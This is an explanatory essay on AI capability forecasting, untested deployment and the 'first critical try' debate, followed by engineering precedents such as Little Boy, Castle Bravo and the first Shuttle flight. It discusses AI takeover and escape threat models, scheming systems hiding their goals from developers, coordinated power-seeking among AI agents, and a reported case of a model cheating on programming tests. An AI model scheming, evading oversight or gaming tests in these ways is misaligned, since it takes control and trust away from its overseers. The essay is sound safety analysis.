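# Predictability of AI capabilities and the risk of a first untested deployment

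## What an untested deployment is, and the argument from predictability

A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Its developers train it and then find out what it can do, because they do not program its abilities directly. People can start relying on the most capable models for real work before anyone has tested them under the conditions that matter. Some researchers and companies hope to make deployment safer by estimating a model's abilities in advance. Others think the serious danger lies in situations that no test can reproduce, so even a perfect estimate of ability would not remove most of that danger.

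Deployment means putting a model to real use, either inside the company that built it (internal deployment) or with outside users (external deployment). A deployment is untested if no earlier test has reproduced the model's level of ability or the conditions of its use.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is unpolished. Post-training refines it, partly with further examples and partly with reinforcement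 learning, which rewards outputs that people approve or that pass automatic checks. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access, filters against harmful content, or tools that let it work through long tasks by itself as an "agent". Finally, they deploy the model and monitor it.

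In practice the stages overlap. Developers save versions of the model ("snapshots") while training continues, and a good snapshot is useful to the company's own engineers long before public release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff could previously use a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested that it was ready. Because Mythos Preview showed early signs of unusual ability, Anthropic added a 24-hour review before wide internal use. That use began on 24 February 2026, and the system card was published on 7 April. Leading companies usually use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

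Companies differ in how much testing they want before using a model internally. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one company said that outside safety tests came before broad internal use, and another said they came afterwards. A third had completed only the outside tests for cyber-offence, scheming (a model covertly pursuing a goal of its own) and the model's awareness of its situation. California, New York and the European Union have rules that ask developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, but Kwon and Casper (2026) compared AI regulations enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that they vary widely in whether they cover internal deployment. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that legislators forbid any internal use beyond safety testing for a fixed period,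 initially ten days and possibly ninety later.

All this matters mainly because a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, makes this argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It compares the usual practice of testing models before release with crash tests for cars, which make sense because a car mainly endangers people after its sale. Before a model is released, thieves can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, and an agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere.

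### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when people use or prompt it well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between skill and tendency with a hypothetical AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks to maximise output, but has a bias about gender or age. Its schedules are unfair and often inefficient because of this bias, even though it has the skill to find the best schedule whenever gender and age play no part.

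The difference also shows up in the mathematics. For a capability, the standard model of test-taking gives the probability of success as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. More ability always helps, and success is an even bet when ability equals difficulty. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one that rises past a lower limit and one that falls past an upper limit. This gives a hill, because too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. Take a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. On average these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless system goes for the 500 and an overcautious one takes the 10, though both may be perfectly able to do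 the sum.

### Three senses of "untested"

In the simplest sense, a deployment is untested if nobody has tested the model at all. This is rarely true of a released model as a whole, but a model can easily go untested for a particular hazard, and so can a snapshot that is still in training. METR points out that tests scheduled for just before release come too late to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use.

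More often, people have tested the model, but under conditions unlike those of real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. A test may be too short, its tasks may be too tidy, or the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did not test the model hard enough in long autonomous sessions, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later internal use.

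A deployment can also be untested because the tests were done on a different, usually weaker, model. For example, a company may have shown that its monitoring software catches last year's model when it cheats, and then rely on the same software for this year's. A milder case can occur within a single release. Trials with human experts take so long that Anthropic ran its biological weapons trials on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, then used scores on automated tests to argue that the snapshot and the final model were comparable. Applying test results from one generation of models to the next requires a much larger assumption than applying them from one snapshot to another.

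### Forecast, measurement, observation

Developers can learn about a model's abilities at three points. The first is before training, when they can only forecast by extrapolating from smaller or older models. They can do this with scaling laws, for instance, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's average error from its size, data and computing power. A forecast can influence whether the company trains the model, and it leaves months to prepare safeguards.

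Once a model has been trained, developers can measure what it does instead of predicting it, though the results depend on how realistic the tests are and how hard the testers try to draw out the model's full ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that when a test finds no sign of a dangerous ability or behaviour, this does not yet prove that the model lacks it. After deployment, developers can also observe the model in use. Only this gives evidence from real conditions, but people are already exposed to any danger by then, so it helps only if they can survive and correct the first failures.

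A company's warning about a model can be a forecast or a measurement, and the two are easy to confuse. A company that waits for a measurement will have already built the model. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI labels Critical. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. This confirmation was a measurement, made before the public release, and it led to stronger safeguards.

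### What "predictable" can mean

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators of an AI system, such as its performance or safety. The aim is to predict the quality of the outcome, which doesn't require foreseeing every word a model writes. A user who asks for an original speech, for example, would not want to know its exact wording in advance.

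The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys on average. One fails in a simple pattern that depends on how winding the road is, so its passengers can avoid routes where it is likely to fail. Another's failures follow no pattern that anyone can find. The paper calls the conditions under which a system will predictably work its "validity envelope".

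Formally, the paper measures *un*predictability as the smallest average error that any available predictor can reach:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(\hat p(V_{t+h} \mid H_{\le t}),\, v)\,\big].$$

Here $V_{t+h}$ is the indicator at a time $h$ steps ahead, $H_{\le t}$ is everything observed so far, $v$ is what actually happens, and $S$ is a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of prediction methods that a budget $b$ allows. Predictability therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the system, so an outcome that looks random today may become predictable with better methods or more data. Predictability is also not desirable by itself, since a system that always fails scores a perfect zero.

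The paper also separates kinds of prediction that differ greatly in difficulty. A prediction can be about a single request or an average over thousands, about seconds from now or years from now, and about an existing system or one that nobody has built. Success with one kind is weak evidence about another. In one experiment the paper reports, researchers trained a small program to predict when versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would fail at reformatting data. By rejecting requests with an estimated chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This result is useful, but it covers existing models on short tasks of a familiar type. Forecasting the dangerous abilities of next year's model requires predicting much further ahead, about a system that does not exist yet, from few past cases.

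### The argument in five premises

METR advises developers to forecast the abilities of future models and to "avoid developing models that their mitigations cannot safely handle". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar idea company policy. It sets High and Critical thresholds of ability and ties safeguards to each. The reasoning behind such policies can be written out as follows.

1. Developers can estimate a new system's abilities in advance, accurately enough for the purpose.
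2. Those abilities will not jump further than the safety margin allows. The safety margin is the distance that developers keep between the ability that triggers precautions and the ability they judge dangerous.
3. Knowing the abilities shows which safeguards the system needs.
4. Safeguards and lessons from weaker systems carry over to the new one.
5. Developers act on the warning.

Therefore, advance knowledge of abilities lowers the risk of an untested deployment.

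Suppose a company forecasts that its next model will be able to break into well-defended computer networks. If the forecast is roughly right (premise 1) and the model does not turn out far stronger than expected (premise 2), the company knows roughly what the model will be able to do. It concludes that it must restrict access, watch for attempted break-ins and guard the model's weights more closely (premise 3). The monitoring it developed on the current model still works on the next one (premise 4). If the preparations are late, the company waits to deploy the model (premise 5). This last premise depends on people and incentives. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them.

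The conclusion is only that predictability lowers the risk, so a defender can accept that some risk remains. The argument also doesn't require precise forecasts. An estimate with a large error is good enough if the safety margin is larger still, and a rough warning a year ahead may be more useful than an exact measurement the day before release. If the premises hold only partly, the benefit shrinks but doesn't disappear. It does depend on all of them, though, so a developer who forecasts abilities perfectly gains little if no known safeguard works at the forecast level.

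### The opposing thesis

The opposing view is that a deployment can be dangerous even when developers know a system's abilities well, because some of its behavior cannot be tested beforehand. Suppose developers correctly forecast that the next model could disempower humanity if it tried. They still would not know whether it would try. Testing how it behaves with that power would require giving it the power, and a failure at that point might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Joe Carlsmith have both written at length about this problem, called the "first critical try".

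Someone who holds this view can grant premises 1 and 2 but dispute premises 3 and 4, arguing that what a system can do does not show what it tends to do, and that safeguards proven on weak systems may fail on strong ones for reasons that appear only in the strong ones. OpenAI concedes part of this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Aviation and nuclear power rely on "safety cases", which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls it a challenge to make such arguments as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

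A more radical version also attacks premise 1. The forum essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* assumes that a more intelligent agent has a better internal model of the world. It argues that an observer would have to reproduce that model to predict the agent's actions, and that a less intelligent observer cannot do this because its own model is worse. The essay adds that people should expect to get worse at forecasting capabilities too.

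That last step does not follow from the proof, which is about individual actions. A chess player facing a far stronger program cannot predict its next move but can confidently predict that it will win. That prediction is easy, though, because the player knows the program is trying to win. If an AI system's goals are uncertain, an observer might know its strength just as well but not what it would use that strength for.

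## The first critical try: failures that leave no second attempt

A first critical try is the first time a system could fail in a way that people could not survive or undo. Engineers usually get complicated things right by building them, seeing how they fail and rebuilding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this method will stop working for the most powerful AI systems, because the failure engineers would learn the most from would kill them and everyone else who could learn from it.

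Yudkowsky's argument is about alignment, the task of giving an AI system goals that are safe for people. He sets a low standard for success, writing in 2022 that he would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the task is possible, and expects that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. With a textbook of those ideas from the future, he thinks they could probably build a safe superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost all mental work) in six months. But developers don't have that textbook, and they can't try again after a failure if the system is dangerous enough.

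### Why a safe test leaves out the decisive conditions

Developers can correct a system's behaviour in training only while it is too weak to kill them. When they later deploy a system strong enough to do so, the good behaviour they trained has to hold in conditions they have never sampled. More experiments of the same kind don't close this gap, because a safe experiment is by definition one that the system could not have turned into a catastrophe.

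Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think the new conditions will differ in ways that matter. A system first seriously considers overpowering its operators when it expects to succeed. Other problems, such as behaving well to mislead the developers, appear only above a certain level of intelligence. Developers who foresee such a problem could provoke it early in a weaker system and study it there. This would be enough only if they foresaw every dangerous problem, reproduced each one in the weaker system, and found remedies that still worked in the stronger one. A sharp rise in ability might also cause several problems to appear at once.

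He also doesn't think the world can stay with weak systems, because chips and know-how spread. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe the same gap in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as one between "before" and "after". "Before" is when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and "after" is when it could. Adler, reviewing the book, contrasts this with ordinary dangerous research, where the experimenters may die but their colleagues carry on.

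The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, gives the example of people who are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town. If he behaves well, they learn how he acts while townspeople watch him and can still throw him out, but not whether he would order the army to intimidate parliament.

A developer might try to get around this by tricking a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, to see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI which falls for the trick is not the AI that matters. An AI that has only heard about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail. A developer might instead study an AI's internal workings in the laboratory and use theory to predict how they would change once it really could take over.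 That prediction would depend entirely on a theory that nobody has tested in the conditions it describes. Newtonian mechanics had an enormous record of success, but an engineer who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would still fail. The warnings available beforehand were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

### The Maginot Line, and learning enough

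In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the argument and suggested calling it the problem of irretrievability. He complained that people kept taking "one shot" to mean that nothing can be learned from experiments on weaker systems. He thinks something can be learned from them, but doubts it will be enough. His main historical example is the Maginot Line.

France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929, applying what it had learned from the First World War. The forts were well equipped, with underground railways and air conditioning, but they did not cover every border. French commanders calculated that the Ardennes forest would hold up a German army for at least three days and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. They disregarded war games in which the Germans crossed faster. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes quickly, and France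 fell before it could correct the gap in its defences.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to argue that gradual change isn't enough to make a problem safe. German battalions crossed the border one after another, and the French could learn from each clash, but not in time to rebuild their defences. The failure of a large undertaking can be permanent even if failures in many of its parts can be fixed. For example, the founders of a shoe company can redesign the shoe as often as they like, but they usually get only one try at building the company.

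Some readers replied that in a war both sides have a single attempt, and that Germany's attempt succeeded. This is a fair objection to part of the rhetoric, because having only one attempt makes failure final without making it likely. To argue that failure is likely, Yudkowsky relies on a separate claim, that researchers understand the inside of an AI system far less well than NASA's engineers understood the Mars Observer probe, which NASA still lost.

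### What makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, separated these claims in a 2024 analysis. He first observes that critical tries are common. People make one whenever they act on an assumption that would lead to disaster if it were false. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that nobody has poisoned it, and would not live to learn from being wrong. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. Avoiding a failure altogether means avoiding it the first time and every time after. The need to succeed at the first attempt therefore depends on how bad failure would be, however unlikely it is.

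Carlsmith adds that developers can still learn from failures that people survive, including an AI caught trying to take over. People have also done some very hard things correctly the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough. He thinks the core worry about AI is that no practice will be similar enough. That claim needs its own support, because it doesn't follow from failure being final.

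He also questions what it means to "get it right". Suppose developers cannot tell whether a new model is scheming. If their training method never produces schemers, every way of proceeding is safe and they need no special skill. But proceeding is still a frightening gamble, because they don't know this.

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability of one or more AI systems to disempower humanity. Until some AI has this ability, people are safe because no attempt could succeed. After that, people are safe only if the systems that could succeed do not try, which depends on those systems' goals. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

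| Kind | What would be possible | Prospects of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Plausible, and worth aiming for |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents could take over together, and could coordinate to do so | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a group of AI agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
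| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they have a common origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. A thousand such copies could therefore have a unilateral advantage. To prevent that, he would keep power widely distributed and continue improving defensive technology, so that the rest of the world stays strong relative to any one system. This becomes difficult if a system can copy or improve itself very quickly.

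Coordination between AIs is a problem because defending against one AI may require others. Stopping a superhuman hacker may take a superhuman AI defender, and supervising an AI whose work nobody can follow may take another AI. If only agents B, C and D hold agent A in check, the four together may have more power than anyone opposing them. They might still be unable to coordinate, for example if people monitor every channel between them. Software that people can verify and AI tools that are not agents could also take over some of the defence. Yudkowsky and Soares are unimpressed by plans in which AI systems police each other, and point out in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that humanity would get only one attempt at making such a plan work, too.

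AI systems' attempts to seize power can be correlated without any agreement between the systems. One AI might escape from its developer and spread across servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere without knowing of the first. People may have dealt with the first escape if the second begins six months later, but they may not have if it begins within a few days. Carlsmith suggests several ways such attempts could happen close together. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power look easier to many systems at once, or one visible rebellion could lead others to join what they expect to be the winning side.

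### Knowing when the try is happening

Carlsmith notes that people may not know when the first critical try is happening. A system's chance of taking over is a matter of degree, so there may be a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last, with no clear moment when an advantage appears. Even if people get through the first critical try, they will face later ones with more powerful systems.

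A capability forecast could supply some of this missing knowledge. If developers knew that their next model would be far too weak to take over, they could deploy it as an experiment, since they would survive any failure. If they knew that it might be strong enough, they could confine it, delay it or not train it. But they would then depend on the forecast being right. Carlsmith points out that a developer who deploys a model because it supposedly cannot do something catastrophic is making a critical try with respect to that claim. If the model turned out to be strong enough to take over, the developer would have made the first critical try believing that any failure would be survivable.

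Whether an AI system can take over depends on the obstacles it faces as well as its ability, so even a perfect forecast of ability would leave part of the question open. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book critically in *More Was Possible* (2025), made this point in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms's reply to her. She thinks there is no particular level of intelligence at which a system becomes able to take over the world. Some imagined takeovers, for example, depend on engineering new organisms, and the biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could do this without many slow real-world experiments. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI systems outperform human experts but cannot take over by themselves. Outcomes in that range depend heavily on how people respond and on the other AI systems they have to help them.

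A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of the case for extreme risk, argues that if systems roughly as good as people at software engineering and computer security are in use for several years before vastly superhuman ones appear, the superhuman ones will enter a world quite different from today's. According to the reply, the essay probably did need rewriting on this point.

An invented example shows how much this affects the date. Suppose that a single scale could measure both the strength of the leading AI and the strength of the world's defences, and that the defences start 10 points ahead. The AI gains $g_A$ points a year and the defences gain $g_R$. If the AI gains faster, it catches up after

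$$t = \frac{10}{g_A - g_R}$$

years. Let forecasters know for certain that the AI gains 5 points a year. If the defences gain 3, the crossing comes after five years. If they gain 4, it comes after ten years, and if they gain only 2, after a little over three. So forecasters who know everything about the AI could still be wrong about the date by a factor of three. Real defences would be harder to measure than this, especially if they consist partly of AI systems that might not do their job when it counts.

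### Whether gradual progress gives more attempts

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims. One is that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and the other is that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot by trial and error. Sam Marks added that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study the problem and test remedies.

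Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects the sharp division into before and after. Today a failure may mean that an attacker gets a model to leak private data. He sees many stages between that and a failure that kills everyone, with lessons at each. He argues that AI systems pursuing hidden goals would have to be perfect at hiding them to give no sign, and they are not perfect at anything else. In his version of the Bob story, many generations of Bobs start as interns, go on to manage teams, and perhaps later run a real town and then a province. Barak finds it unlikely that they would all seem entirely helpful until the day they became dictators. He still doesn't conclude that things will go well, and says that humanity could have many tries and fail at all of them.

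Collier makes the argument most directly. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but that it has spent years in between. She thinks the book's case depends on a radical break between today's systems and the first dangerous one, and that the book hardly defends this assumption.

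Harms replies with the analogy of an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Everything engineers know about spacecraft would be relevant, but they would still get only one attempt. Similarly, he argues, a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails may teach people something useful, but it gives them no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. In his view, gradual progress provides valuable practice on easier problems but no additional attempts at the hard one.

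The asteroid comparison is helpful partly because it differs from the AI case in how many attempts early warning allows. If the astronomers had seen the asteroid years earlier, engineers could have sent a mission, watched it fail and sent another. Launching a misaligned superintelligence prevents any further attempt, so a forecast gives developers more time to prepare but doesn't let them repeat the launch.

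Others have questioned whether early failures would be as informative as Barak expects. One of his co-authors on a study of scheming warned that the rate of observed misbehaviour could fall to zero and look like progress. Developers have reasons to train away whatever bad behaviour they see, and models are getting better at recognising tests, so the underlying problem could remain. Researchers would also most easily catch systems that hide their intentions badly, and these may differ in important ways from systems that hide them well. Progress can also be continuous but so fast that there is little time to learn from one system before the next.

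These replies show that a gap exists and that learning across it could go wrong, but not how often it will. One sceptic observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody tested it there. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much carries over from one level of ability to the next, and the two sides have moved closer. In the discussion with Harms, Collier withdrew her most extreme description of what the book assumes. She said she would accept the claim that there is an "unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying, and objected only to the claim of certainty. A defender of the book agreed that it had not shown that everyone would certainly die.

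### Would smaller steps help?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how small steps might add up to a large one. Suppose developers have an AI that they can trust with machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask it to build a successor that people can trust with 24-month tasks. The successor builds another, and so on. No system has to align one that is vastly more capable than itself, and as the systems become harder to supervise, more AI labour is available to supervise them. Many 12-month agents could grade the work of one 24-month agent, or set it hard forecasting questions taken from history whose answers only they have.

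Critics of the essay replied that it takes for granted the hardest part, a trustworthy first system. One of them pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Software can check whether a model has tampered with its tests, but no comparable check exists for whether a proposed change to an AI would make it more trustworthy or just better at evading supervision.

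An illustrative calculation shows what the hope for small steps requires. The numbers are invented. Let ability rise by a total amount $D$, split into $n$ equal steps, and suppose that each step ends in an unrecoverable failure with probability

$$p = k\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^{a}.$$

Here $k$ sets the overall level of risk and $a$ describes how fast the risk falls as the steps get smaller. Adding up the $n$ steps gives a total of about

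$$n \cdot k\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^{a} = kD^{a}\,n^{1-a}.$$

If $k = 0.2$ and $D = 1$, a single leap carries a risk of 0.2. The effect of dividing the leap into ten steps then depends only on $a$.

| $a$ | Risk of each of ten steps | Sum of the ten | Total if the steps are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

With $a = 2$, a step half as large carries a quarter of the risk, and taking ten steps instead of one cuts the total from 0.2 to 0.02. This would be roughly right if safeguards tolerated small changes but broke under large ones, and if people found and repaired the weak points before moving on. With $a = 1$, half the step carries half the risk, so the total stays at 0.2 however many steps developers take. With $a = 0.5$, smaller steps increase the total risk. That could happen if every new model brought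 its own chance of a blunder, however small the step.

Continuity alone therefore doesn't support Collier's inference to safety, since progress is equally smooth in all three rows of the table. Small steps help only if $a$ is above 1, which requires lessons to transfer well over short distances and people to use the time between steps to learn them. Ten models released within a month, with nobody examining one before training the next, would be closer to one large step than to ten small ones. Nobody has measured $a$ for catastrophic failures, and nobody could measure it directly, because a complete observation would require a catastrophe.

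The formula also fails if the risk comes from a single unknown fact, such as whether a training method produces schemers. Dividing the rise into steps doesn't change that fact, but it might still help if an early step revealed it while people could still stop.

If the steps never end, the risk of each one has to keep falling. If the risk of the $i$-th step is $0.02/i$, the sum of the risks still grows without limit, and failure is eventually certain if the steps are independent. If the risk falls as $0.02/i^2$ instead, the sum never exceeds about 0.033. So developers who pass the first critical try have to make each more powerful generation safer than the last, fast enough to keep the sum of the risks bounded.

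### When the risk sits in one step

The calculation so far assumes that a small change in ability causes at most a small change in behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. A system that wants to take over has no reason to try until it expects to succeed, so its behaviour may change suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly.

Suppose that crossing this threshold carries a risk $q$ of unrecoverable failure, whatever the size of the step in which it happens. The total is then roughly

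$$q + (n-1)\,k\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^{a}.$$

With $q = 0.15$ and the favourable $a = 2$, the total risk is about 0.168 for ten steps and about 0.152 for a hundred. Smaller steps remove nearly all of the ordinary risk but do not change $q$.

One participant in the debate over Barak's review worked through a similar case. An AI's estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act when the estimate reaches 23%. Its developers see nothing wrong through day 22. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it makes its attempt on day 18, when its real chance is only 18%. If the company stops it, people can study a system they know to be dangerous, though they have run an 18% risk of losing everything. They still have to find a change that will keep working when the AI's real chance of success is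 23% or higher, and the AI may no longer fall for the trick.

How much of the total risk belongs in $q$ depends on the AI systems. Barak expects many systems from different companies, and some of them could misjudge their chances and act too early. Those early attempts would spread the risk over several steps and give warnings. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might also act on a 10% chance of success. But an AI that expected its successors to share its goals could wait for them.

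Developers could use a capability forecast to work out roughly which step contains the threshold, if they also know how strong the world's defences are. But the AI's own estimate of its chances triggers the change, and that estimate may differ from the developers'. Developers could delay the threshold until a later system by strengthening the defences before that step.

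## Engineering cases in which prediction stood in for a test

Engineers have sometimes used a machine for the first time without a full test, relying on calculation and tests of its parts. Some of these machines worked as predicted. In other cases the prediction was badly wrong, and the outcome depended on how much margin for error people had left. A few well-documented cases help show what engineers have to know before a prediction can replace a test.

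### The uranium bomb and the plutonium bomb

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb, Little Boy, on Hiroshima without having exploded one like it before. It had tested its plutonium design three weeks earlier, at Trinity in New Mexico, because officials were not sure it would work, according to the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons*.

Little Boy worked like a gun, firing one piece of enriched uranium into another so that together they could sustain a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split further atoms. Bringing the pieces together took far longer than the chain reaction itself, so the bomb would fizzle if the reaction started too early. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, this was not a significant problem with uranium, but it ruled out a plutonium gun. In April 1944 Emilio Segrè's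 team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed both bombs, found that one form of plutonium, plutonium-240, released neutrons that would inevitably start the reaction too early. The plutonium bomb therefore had to use implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides at once, which is faster but harder to get right. Los Alamos learned that the plutonium gun would fail by measuring the material, without building the bomb.

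Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, writes in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* that the laboratory rigorously tested every component of the uranium bomb. In early 1945 physicists also ran experiments with a device called the Dragon, which dropped a piece of uranium compound through a larger assembly so that a chain reaction grew for a fraction of a second and then died away. A retired Los Alamos physicist told Carr that these experiments gave the final verification that the bomb would work. Carr calls the bomb's success "a mathematical certainty".

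Mathematics could not guarantee that the untested uranium bomb would work, because it cannot guarantee that a fuse will work. *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, acknowledges that Los Alamos also had no uranium to spare for a test. The Department of Energy adds that Trinity reassured the physicists, because the more complicated design had worked. Trinity confirmed that a chain reaction of the kind both bombs needed produces a huge explosion, but it could not confirm that the uranium bomb's gun would fire. The prediction was also fairly undemanding, because the physicists needed to know that the bomb would explode but not exactly how powerfully.

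Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, wrote in 1945 that nobody wanted to try the plutonium bomb for the first time over enemy territory. If it failed, the surprise would be lost and the enemy might recover the plutonium. A failed uranium bomb would have had much the same consequences, but that design went untested because the physicists trusted it more and had too little uranium for a test.

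### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel, at Bikini in the Pacific. Although this was a test, the safety of the people around it depended on predictions. The bomb's designers predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual explosion was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

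The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a nuclear reaction. Neutrons can turn both forms of lithium in the fuel into tritium, a form of hydrogen that takes part in fusion. The designers supposedly counted on lithium-6 and forgot that fast neutrons would also turn lithium-7 into tritium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a similar account, that scientists did not realise how much the lithium fuel would add.

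*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that the lithium-7 explanation is false. In new calculations with Los Alamos's modern software, lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion. Bates and Chadwick, both Los Alamos scientists, asked the Livermore laboratory for an independent check, which gave similar results. They suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.

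The designers knew little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test put the likelihood of one tritium-producing reaction at about 50 millibarns. By July, Los Alamos had a broader estimate of 325 millibarns, close to the modern figure. People blamed this sixfold error for decades, though the number turned out to matter little. Engineers learn less from an early failure if they find a real mistake and wrongly conclude that it was the cause.

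How much a wrong forecast matters also depends on the type of harm. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy released. An explosion 2.1 to 2.5 times as large as expected therefore reaches only about 29 to 36% further, which a modest margin of distance would cover. Extra distance protects less well against fallout, because a larger nuclear reaction can produce much more radioactive material, and the wind can carry it a long way in one direction.

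### The first Space Shuttle flight

The Space Shuttle *Columbia* carried two astronauts on its first orbital flight, in April 1981. NASA had never flown a shuttle to orbit without a crew. Engineers normally test a new aircraft in small steps, flying a little higher or faster each time. Young, Underwood and colleagues explain in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle* that this was not feasible for the Shuttle, because once launched it had to go through ascent, orbit, re-entry and landing. NASA rehearsed the landing in 1977 by releasing another orbiter from the back of a Boeing 747. For most of the rest of the flight, it relied on theory and about 46,000 hours of wind-tunnel tests.

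Engineers got one important prediction about *Columbia* wrong, underestimating how strongly its nose would tend to pitch up high in the atmosphere at more than 20 times the speed of sound. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) puts the error at about 0.03 in the pitching-moment coefficient, a unitless measure of this tendency. To keep the craft balanced, the body flap, a hinged panel below the main engines, had to tilt to about 16 degrees, twice the angle engineers had thought necessary.

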